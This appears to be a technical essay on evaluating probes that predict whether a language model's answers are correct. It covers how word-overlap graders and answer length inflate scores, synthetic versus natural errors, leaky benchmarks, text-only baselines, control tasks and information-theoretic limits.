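Difficulty, fame, answer type and topic are all available from the question, before the model has written anything. The answer adds further features, and length is the easiest to measure. Long answers may be wrong more often, for instance because a model that lacks a fact surrounds its guess with detail. Length then does predict errors, but anyone can measure it without a probe. The grader may also be more likely to mark long answers wrong, whether or not they are right, in which case length predicts the grader's mistakes. A probe trained on that grader's labels can learn both patterns, and both raise its test score if the same grader labels the test questions.

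### How word-overlap grading penalises wordy answers

Many evaluations grade answers with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as right if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

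Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One word of twelve matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 × (1/12 × 1) / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

Grading by word-overlap F1 can fail a correct answer because it is too long. An answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so at a threshold of 0.3 it fails if it has more than five words. A wrong answer can also pass. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the model answers "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes.

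The effect on a whole dataset can be large. Janiak's team gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the search queries in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, and told it to be brief. ROUGE-L accepted 8 percent of its answers, while GPT-4o mini, which compared the meaning of each answer with the reference, accepted 39 percent. When the prompt also included five sample questions with short answers, ROUGE-L accepted 21 percent and GPT-4o mini 36 percent. The model did slightly worse according to GPT-4o mini, so its ROUGE-L score rose because its answers looked more like the references.

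### When a score and a grader share a bias

Grading errors would matter less if they were random. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens to AUROC in that case. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the score under test, their formula simplifies to

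measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½)(a + b − 1)

With a and b both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so a probe and a baseline still rank in the right order, given enough data.

The formula fails if the same property of the answer affects both the score and the grader's errors. Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 30 of each are right, so length is unrelated to correctness. The grader grades every wrong answer and every right short answer correctly, but rejects half of the right long ones.

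| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, graded right | 30 | 15 |
| Right, graded wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong, graded wrong | 20 | 20 |

Scoring answers only by how short they are gives an AUROC of 0.5 against true correctness but 0.65 against the grader's labels. A probe trained on these labels can therefore fit them better by using length, and a test set labelled by the same grader will not reveal the problem.

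Santilli's team looked for this effect with seven graders, four question-answering datasets, four models of about seven billion parameters and eight methods of estimating uncertainty, including probes. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Token and character counts, included as baselines, were competitive when graders measured word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Probes were among the methods whose ranking shifted most.

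To decide which grader to trust, the team had four people label each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The language-model judges agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses only recall. Because this version ignores how many extra words an answer contains, a model can pass by listing several other answers along with the right one.

Length is the easiest shared bias to find, but Santilli and colleagues suggest another, related to the popularity of names. Unusual words in an answer may make the model less certain and may also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference, so the grader wrongly rejects answers the model was unsure about. A probe that measures familiarity would then look better than it is, and a length-only score would not show why.

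### How much length predicts under a better grader

Janiak and colleagues put length up against established detectors and graded the same answers twice. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). None of the detectors was a trained probe. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own tokens, semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, and Eigenscore measures how widely the hidden states of several answers spread. For Mistral without sample questions in the prompt, the average AUROCs over the three datasets were:

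| Score | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Eigenscore | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Under ROUGE-L, counting the words in an answer beats all of the detectors. Under the better grader, answer length loses about two thirds of its advantage over chance, which is a fair estimate of how much of that advantage came from the grading. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9 percent, is for perplexity's score on NQ-Open, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and is calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the fall is 31 percent.

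Eigenscore uses hidden states, so its drop is relevant to probes too. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The team also devised eRank, a measure based on the spread of the hidden states within one answer. Its AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.93 under ROUGE-L and 0.68 under GPT-4o mini, which they present as an example of a faulty grader misleading researchers as they develop a method. They also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC under ROUGE-L on NQ-Open had risen from 0.85 to 0.96.

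Some of the relation between length and error remains when a language model grades the answers. With sample questions in the prompt and GPT-4o mini as grader, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because a model adds context to keep them coherent, and because early mistakes lead to further ones. Length ranked last under language-model judges in Santilli's experiments, but a method can come last and still beat chance. Santilli's prompt also asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably left less variation in length from which to predict errors.

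### Refusals, hedges and opening words

Refusals are the easiest kind of failure to recognise from the text. Orgad and colleagues left them out of their probing data, but Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations. With sample questions in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 from SQuAD, and refusals made up 27 percent of the answers labelled wrong in each dataset. When refusals are counted as hallucinations, a detector could get a good part of its AUROC from detecting apologies, which also stand out by their length where the normal answer is a word or two.

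Refusals do not explain the whole length effect, however. Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions in the same setting, and answer length still had an AUROC of 0.73. It is safest to report refusals as a separate outcome and test the probe on attempted answers. Detecting both refusals and wrong answers may be useful in a system that must decide when to call for help, but a high score for detecting refusals is not evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

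Hedging is a weaker and less regular cue. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong reasoning on the same items, adjusting for length and for which model wrote the reasoning. In one of two tasks, wrong reasoning contained more hedging words per thousand characters. In the other, the estimated difference was in the same direction but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Wrong reasoning also used slightly more varied vocabulary in the first task but more repetitive vocabulary in the second. A probe that learned such a cue on one task could therefore do worse than chance by using it on another.

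### The length of written reasoning

Length can vary far more when a model writes out its reasoning. *U-Space* (2026) finds that wrong reasoning is longer than right reasoning on all four of its benchmarks, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times as long, though the distributions overlap considerably. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses output length alone to predict correctness on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gets AUROCs from 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. This result does not depend on training for long reasoning, since the average AUROC was 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others, contrary to the paper's advance prediction.

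A likely reason is that harder problems take more steps and produce more errors, so length also indicates difficulty. But this relationship depends on the benchmark. In the same paper, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when a length score fitted on one benchmark was applied to another, and length transferred worst of all the signals measured.

These numbers are useful context for a well-known probing result from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which examined the intermediate answers that reasoning models reach and then reconsider. Zhang, Chen and colleagues split the reasoning of six open models wherever words such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the true one. The probe predicted whether the answer was correct from the last layer's hidden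 state at the last token of the piece. It was a small neural network that often reduced to a linear classifier. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles.

Zhang's team conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct. The main text gives no length-only score for comparison, and 0.84 on MATH is at the bottom of the range that length alone reached on nearly the same test problems. The comparison is not strict, because the length scores are for final answers and come from other models. But a probe could use length, or something close to it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows that a linear probe can read from the hidden state how far through its reasoning a model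 is, although less reliably in long reasoning. Such a cue may also help predict correctness in this data. The 491 MATH test problems supplied 3,380 pieces, about seven each, and problems the model struggles with probably supplied more pieces than average and more of the wrong answers.

Two of Zhang's results count against length as the full explanation. Probes trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, or the reverse, had an AUROC within 0.04 of a probe trained on the test dataset. In the other paper, length lost more AUROC than that as a predictor when transferred between datasets. But the two papers used different benchmarks, and a probe that relied only on length could also transfer well if longer reasoning meant more errors in both datasets.

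In the other result, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning as soon as the probe's score for an intermediate answer passed 0.85. Accuracy on MATH was 88.2 percent, against 88.6 percent without early stopping, and the model wrote 24 percent fewer tokens. When they compared this with stopping after a fixed number of pieces, using a similar number of tokens, the probe reached 87.4 percent and the fixed rule about 82.5 percent. The probe's score must therefore reflect more than the number of attempts. It might still reflect the difficulty of the problem, since stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones would also beat a fixed rule, or a confident tone in the text.

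Zhang's team also found that correctness was partly predictable before the model had written the intermediate answer. They mainly report accuracy, which peaked at 79 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way into a piece. About 77 percent of that model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so predicting that every answer was right would have been almost as accurate as the probe at its peak.

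Reading every response at the same point excludes length more cleanly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this 48 tokens into the reasoning, and keeps only the 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer. Hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.76. The average and lowest token probabilities scored 0.52, and a simple classifier based on word counts in the question and those 48 tokens scored 0.64. Only 45 of the eventual answers were wrong, so the lead of 0.12 over the word counts has a wide confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.21. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar gap after eight tokens, where a probe beat a combination of length and next-token entropy by more than 0.21. But length can hardly vary that early, and a probe at that point may be reading little except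 the question, so a fixed cutoff does not control for the question's difficulty.

### Wrong answers that no model gave

In the experiments so far, the model produced the wrong answers itself. Many datasets instead supply wrong answers, which researchers feed to the model while recording its hidden states. *Mycelium* (2026) calls these errors synthetic, as opposed to the natural errors a model makes while doing its task, and warns that performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones.

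Synthetic errors can be extremely easy to detect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) builds 400 statements from lists of capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, and swaps the key word in half of them, for example replacing Paris with Berlin as the capital of France. Probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.998. The model would almost never write "Berlin" there itself, so the probe may be detecting only that the word is unexpected. Detecting unexpected words is little help with the model's own mistakes, which are usually words it found likely.

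CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, tested the transfer directly. They used three tasks in which the model works from a source: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. They counted anything the source does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. For natural examples, Llama-2-13B wrote responses and three annotators marked the unsupported parts of each. For artificial examples in the news task, the team used existing human-written summaries that people had edited to introduce errors. In the other two tasks, they changed the source so that a human-written response no longer fitted it.

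The team measured F1, this time for detecting responses that contain a hallucination. F1 depends on how common hallucinations are, so the last column gives the F1 of random guessing, with the probability of flagging a response set to maximise F1 on natural examples.

| Task | Trained and tested on natural | Trained and tested on artificial | Trained on artificial, tested on natural | Weighted coin on natural |
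|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On the restaurant task, a probe that was almost perfect on artificial errors did no better than random guessing on natural ones. The shortage of artificial training data can explain some of the loss on news summaries, but not on the other two tasks, which had enough. A probe trained on natural errors in news summaries scored only 0.17 on artificial ones, although the natural and artificial versions of the other two tasks were closer. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest different annotation rules as a possible cause of the news result. The two sets also had different authors, since a model wrote all of the natural responses and people wrote the artificial ones.

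### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Ready-made answers can also differ in style. HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, pairs correct answers with false ones that ChatGPT generated. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) found that the benchmark's false answers are usually longer than the correct ones. On the question-answering part, labeling every answer of more than 27 characters a hallucination is 93 percent accurate, while GPT-3.5 was 63 percent accurate when it judged the answers. They advise against using the benchmark at all.

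Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report in *PARALLAX* that one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 on answers that Llama-3.3-70B wrote itself. A drop is consistent with the length result, but its size is doubtful because another table in the paper gives an AUROC of 0.64 for a probe of this type trained and tested on the supplied answers.

The title of Turner and Kurzeja's post refers to a different weakness, which is that TruthfulQA's answer options can help identify the correct one without the question. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, and its original multiple-choice version offers one correct answer among several false ones. Two tricks narrow the choice. First, if one option implies another, it cannot be the only correct one. For example, if one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that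 it is about smoking marijuana, both must be false. Second, when most of the options resemble each other, the odd one out is usually correct. By Turner and Kurzeja's count on 256 questions, combining the tricks should give up to 79.6 percent accuracy. Their implementation, which gave a language model the options but not the question, reached 67 percent, compared with 22 percent for guessing.

TruthfulQA's developers quickly fixed this flaw. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one correct and one incorrect option. They picked the incorrect option by hand to express the misconception, and matched it to the correct one in format and length where they could. They also argue that the old flaw did little damage. If models had been using the extra options as clues, they should have done better on the old version, but nearly all the models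 they tested did better on the new one.

That argument concerns models that choose an answer without training on the dataset, whereas a probe is fitted to labelled answers. It is normally given one answer at a time, so it cannot compare answers to find the odd one out, but it can use wording. In *judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA's answers, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. A detector using only this cue would have an AUROC of about 0.60. The questions invite misconceptions that a truthful answer often has to deny, so matching answers for length does not remove the cue.

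*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks, including the repaired version of TruthfulQA, without seeing the questions. The paper proposes dropping the options, letting the model answer freely and having a second language model compare the answer with the reference. This also helps with probing because the errors are the model's own, but the correctness labels then depend on the grader again.

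### Testing the labels

A length-only score takes almost no compute. It should use the same training questions, test questions and labels as the probe, so that it can learn whether longer answers are more or less likely to be correct on that dataset. Token and character counts are enough for short answers. For reasoning, the score should also include the number of attempts and the position of the answer, and a marker for refusals is worth adding. If this score comes close to the probe's AUROC, that AUROC gives little reason to think the probe detects anything beyond these surface features. If the score does poorly, that rules out only length as an explanation, and testing for wording requires the fuller text classifiers in the next section.

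Grading the answers again with a second grader shows how much of the length effect is an artefact of the first. The two graders need different weaknesses. A language-model judge and recall-only ROUGE-L might qualify, but ROUGE-L at two thresholds does not. The researcher should also train a second probe on the second grader's labels and test both probes on both sets of labels, because a probe trained only on the first grader's labels has already learned that grader's biases. Santilli and colleagues trained probes on two sets of labels in this way. They also warn against using the same language model as the judge and in the method under test, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. With a probe, this risk is greatest when the tested model grades its own answers, because the probe may learn to predict which answers the model marks as correct.

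Two automatic graders can agree and both be wrong, so people need to check some of the labels. Janiak's team had three annotators label 200 of Mistral's answers on which ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini disagreed. The annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4o mini. This is good evidence for preferring it to ROUGE-L, but because the sample contained only disagreements, it cannot give either grader's error rate on ordinary answers. Estimating those error rates requires a sample that is random, or random within bands of answer length, and the annotators should not see the probe's scores.

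The aim is to find out whether the grader's error rate changes with answer length or with the probe's score. A modest sample can reveal a serious problem. If the grader is wrong about 5 percent of short answers and 20 percent of long ones, 100 labels from each group would estimate the 15-point difference with a standard error of about 4.5 points.

Human labels can also be wrong. Santilli's annotators were instructed to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. This makes the labels consistent, but if the reference omits a correct answer, the annotators will mark that answer wrong and confirm the grader's mistake. To find such cases, someone has to look up the fact.

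## Building a baseline that sees only the text

A length-only score tests for a single shortcut. Researchers can add others, such as page views, question type and refusals, but they cannot be sure they have listed every shortcut in a dataset. They can instead train a classifier on the text itself, using the same graded answers as the probe, and measure how well it predicts the model's errors without hidden states.

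The baseline classifier should read the same text that the probe's hidden state depends on. At the last token of the question, the hidden state depends only on the question, so the fair comparison is a question-only baseline. By the end of the answer, it also depends on the answer's wording, so the probe should be compared with a text-only baseline, which reads both the question and the answer. If the baseline reads less text than this, the probe could outperform it just by using the extra words.

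### Four kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline uses hand-picked features, such as length or page views. It is easy to interpret, but it can only rule out shortcuts that those features measure.

A word-count baseline represents a text by the words and short phrases it contains. It can learn from the grades that the language model tends to get questions containing "album" or "percent" wrong, even if no one suspected this beforehand. But it mostly ignores word order, and it has no information about names that did not appear in its training questions.

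A frozen sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a ready-made text model computes for a whole text. The researcher trains a classifier on these numbers and leaves the text model unchanged. Because similar texts get similar numbers, what the classifier learns about one film also applies to others. But a small text model may compute nearly the same numbers for a famous director and an obscure one.

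Fine-tuning trains the text model's own weights on the graded answers, so the model can learn whatever features of the text predict errors. This is the hardest baseline for a probe to beat. If a probe beats word counts, telltale words don't explain its lead, but the difficulty of the question or the fame of its subject still might. Any shortcut that explains a lead over a well-trained, fine-tuned text model must be one that model could not learn from its training data.

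### Hand-measured features and the decision to look things up

The broadest test of hand-measured question features comes from research on a related problem, deciding when a model should look something up before answering. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) collected 27 features in seven groups, including the number of Wikidata facts about the entities in the question, page views, how often the names occur in a large text collection, the type of question and the number of reasoning steps it needs. They trained classifiers on these features to predict whether LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct needed retrieved documents, and tested them on 500 questions from each of six datasets.

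They report that the features match methods based on the model's own uncertainty, with fewer calls to the model. The results on two of the datasets show how:

| How the system decides | Natural Questions: accuracy | Looked up | TriviaQA: accuracy | Looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks up | 44.6% | 0% | 63.6% | 0% |
| Always looks up | 49.6% | 100% | 61.0% | 100% |
| Page views | 49.8% | 92% | 63.2% | 15% |
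| Question type | 49.6% | 88% | 64.0% | 29% |
| Model's token uncertainty | 50.6% | 58% | 65.0% | 22% |
| Perfect decisions | 60.8% | 55% | 73.6% | 36% |

The feature-based systems retrieved for nearly every question on Natural Questions, where retrieval usually helps, and did about as well as a system that always retrieves. They rarely retrieved on TriviaQA, where retrieval hurts on average, and did about as well as a system that never retrieves. A classifier can get these results by finding the better fixed policy for each dataset, even if it can't tell which questions the model will get wrong. The uncertainty-based method was not much better, since one percentage point is only five questions here. AdaptiveRAG, which uses a T5-based classifier, did no better on TriviaQA, with 62.8 percent accuracy.

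*When to Retrieve* (2024) reports a more extreme case. It rebuilt Mallen and colleagues' popularity threshold for Llama-2 7B, and with the best threshold the system looked up 99.86 percent of the PopQA questions. The accuracy of a whole retrieval system is therefore a poor test of a question-only baseline. A better test would be the baseline's AUROC in predicting whether the model's unaided answers are correct. The baseline would also have to exclude one of Marina's seven groups, because that group consists of LLaMA's stated confidence in its answers.

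### Frozen embeddings against hidden states

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) includes an early comparison of a probe with an embedding baseline. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, making most of the false ones by inserting a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". The model OPT-6.7b processed each statement, and a small neural network learned to classify the statement as true or false from the model's hidden state. The baseline was a network of the same design trained on embeddings from BERT, an older and much smaller text model. Both networks were trained on five topics and tested on the sixth.

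The probe averaged 71 percent accuracy with the best of five layers, compared with 54 percent for BERT and 50 percent for guessing. The other four layers reached between 64 and 69 percent, so the choice of layer does not explain the probe's lead. The comparison is well matched in most respects, because both used the same classifier and training statements and were tested on a new topic.

OPT has learned far more facts than BERT. This matters because swapping in a wrong value leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a reader usually has to know the fact to spot the error. BERT's poor score rules out clues in the wording that BERT could have detected, but it does not show that judging these statements requires access to OPT's hidden states.

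In a further test in the same paper, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT write 245 statements and asked three people to check them. With the decision threshold tuned on 30 percent of the statements, the best probe was 71 percent accurate on the rest and BERT was 57 percent accurate. GPT-4 read only the text of the statements, so it is a text-only baseline by the definition used here, and it was 84 percent accurate on the full set. OPT's hidden states may still carry a signal about its errors, but the probe's lead over BERT partly reflects BERT's limited factual knowledge.

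Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much stronger text model for their baselines. They represented each question as a 3,072-number embedding from OpenAI and trained two classifiers on these embeddings. One was a logistic regression and the other used boosted decision trees, a flexible method that adds up many small trees of yes/no splits. Their probe used hidden states from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. The probe is simpler than a logistic regression. It subtracts the average hidden state for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

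The team trained everything on TriviaQA and tested on TriviaQA and five other datasets. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs are:

| Test questions | Probe | Text, logistic regression | Text, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
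| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the boosted trees beat the probe for every model, by 0.03 to 0.11. The probe did better on average on four of the other five datasets, and no method worked well on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers rely on spurious correlations in TriviaQA, and that the hidden states contain a genuine signal of the model's competence that the question's meaning does not provide.

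The transfer results are evidence for some signal that the embeddings did not supply, but they don't fully support the conclusion, because the classifiers differ as well as their inputs. Boosted trees can fit the details of TriviaQA much more closely than a difference between two averages can. Of the two text baselines, the trees did better on TriviaQA but worse on four of the five new datasets, so the probe's simplicity may explain part of its better transfer. Applying the simple method to the embeddings and boosted trees to the hidden states would separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither experiment.

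It is also unclear whether anything more than familiarity transfers. For one of the models, the highest-scoring correct answers to the birth-year questions were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The arithmetic questions have the form "What is 5 plus 2?", and the size of the numbers, which is visible in the text, probably predicts errors quite well. A classifier trained only on trivia could not have learned this, so the text baselines score low on arithmetic because of their training data, not because the questions lack information.

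### Unequal data, tuning and capacity

The amount of training data can make a comparison between hidden states and text unfair, because the two need different amounts. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their probe did reasonably well when trained on 160 questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full set of 48,540. A flexible text classifier usually needs many more. A small training set can therefore make hidden states look better than text, and a large one can reverse the order. Plotting both scores against the number of training questions shows whether the text baseline has stopped improving.

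A researcher who tries every combination of 32 layers and five token positions trains 160 probes, and reporting the best test score among them will inflate the result. Moreno Cencerrado's team avoided this by choosing the layer on 10,000 separate questions. The baseline should get a similar number of attempts, for example with different text models and settings, and the researcher should again use separate questions to choose the best one.

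A classifier's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit. A probe with enough capacity may memorise its training examples instead of learning anything general from the hidden state. Testing on new questions does not always reveal this, because the same entities and question templates can appear in both the training and test sets. For example, a probe that has memorised that the model does badly on questions about one novelist will also score well on test questions about that novelist.

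### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this kind of memorisation. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on from its hidden state in ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic basis, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

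selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common method of randomly switching off parts of the input during training, did not reliably help.

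A similar control for a correctness probe would assign each entity or question template a random grade and use that grade in both training and testing. If the probe predicts the random grades well, it can recognise entities or templates and memorise their grades. Putting all questions about an entity on the same side of the train-test split prevents the probe from reusing a grade it memorised for that entity.

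Azaria and Mitchell ran a simpler check by shuffling the true and false labels. Their network fitted only 62.5 percent of its training data with the shuffled labels, compared with 86.4 percent with the real ones. They infer that the network cannot simply memorise its training data and must be using patterns in the hidden states. That inference is reasonable, but the check doesn't show which patterns the network uses.

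Selectivity has the same limitation. A probe that reads only difficulty would do well on the real grades and badly on random ones, which are unrelated to difficulty, so it would count as highly selective. High selectivity therefore does not show that the hidden state encodes correctness, because the state may encode only something that correlates with it, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

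Low selectivity can also come from the representation rather than the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 26.0 on the first, probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Randomising the representations instead of the labels does not solve the problem, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two controls are equivalent.

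Shuffling labels in a different way can control for a known shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control in the paper shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn the success rate at each position, but nothing else that carries over to new examples. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

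For a correctness probe, a researcher could shuffle the grades among questions on the same topic. In the earlier example, where accuracy was 90 percent on one topic and 30 percent on the other, a control probe trained on the shuffled grades could still reach an AUROC of 0.81 by learning to tell the topics apart. Only the part of the real probe's score above 0.81 would then be evidence that it uses anything besides topic. This control works for shortcuts that the researcher has thought of and labelled, whereas a text baseline can also detect unexpected ones.

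### Why hidden states cannot contain more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a hidden state cannot contain information, in the literal sense, that the text lacks. This holds for every model and applies to information about correctness.

Their argument uses mutual information, written I(Y; X), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It assumes a reader with unlimited ability to work out what X implies. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no computation on X can increase this quantity. A hidden state h is the result of a computation on the text x, with the model's weights determining which computation it is. If Y is the grade of the model's answer, then

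I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

Pimentel's team proved a stronger result for the complete set of hidden states that BERT computes for a sentence. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one can in principle recover the sentence from them. The inequality then holds in both directions, so the complete set contains exactly as much information as the sentence, though a single hidden state may contain less.

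Mutual information sets no limit on a reader's computing power, so it counts anything that can be computed from the text as information in the text. This includes the model's hidden state, even when it reflects facts that are not in the question. Those facts come from the weights, which are the same for every question, so someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could run the model and obtain the hidden state exactly. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares this to encryption. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the original does, but it is useless to a reader without the key.

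A comparison between a probe and a text baseline measures what a limited predictor can extract from each input with limited data. The model has already processed the text extensively, and its hidden state may make the result easier to extract. Showing this would still be interesting, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the information exists only in the hidden state.

Limited data can produce results that are impossible in theory. When Pimentel and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages, BERT's hidden states appeared to hold more information than fixed word embeddings in only five. In the other six, they appeared to hold slightly less, which the team attributes to the finite training sets. Limited data can also mislead a comparison between a correctness probe and a text baseline. When ten text features match or beat a probe that uses thousands of hidden-state values,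 as they did for Villuri and colleagues, the hidden states may still contain the signal, but the probe may have had too few examples to find it.

Pimentel's team also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about which probe to use. They argue that the best-performing probe, however complex, gives the closest estimate of the information present, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation. Hewitt and Liang want a probe whose success reflects the representation rather than the probe's own learning. For comparing representations with text, the best available predictor for each is the better choice, provided that no entity appears in both training and test data. A simple probe is more informative about whether the signal is in a form that the model's later layers could easily use.

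### Measuring what hidden states add

Once the predictor is limited, "information beyond the text" has an exact definition, which Hewitt and colleagues call conditional V-information. V is the family of predictors allowed, for example all logistic regressions. Let B be the baseline's input, such as the text features. The remaining uncertainty about the grade Y is the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

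H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y | B) over all predictors in V

Here p(Y | B) is the probability that the predictor gave to the grade that turned out to be right. The usable information that hidden states add to the baseline is the reduction in this loss:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

To estimate it, a researcher trains one predictor on the text features and another on the text features and hidden states together, and compares their losses on new questions. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its questions right. A predictor with no input can do no better than always give a probability of 0.6, and its loss is the entropy of the grades, 0.971 bits. Training on different inputs gives these results:

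| Input | Loss in bits | Reduction from 0.971 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.971 | 0 |
| Text features | 0.80 | 0.171 |
| Hidden states | 0.82 | 0.151 |
| Text features and hidden states | 0.74 | 0.231 |

Adding the hidden states to the text features gives a further reduction of 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 bits. The text features account for 0.171 of the total reduction of 0.231 bits, or about 74 percent, and the hidden states account for the remaining 26 percent.

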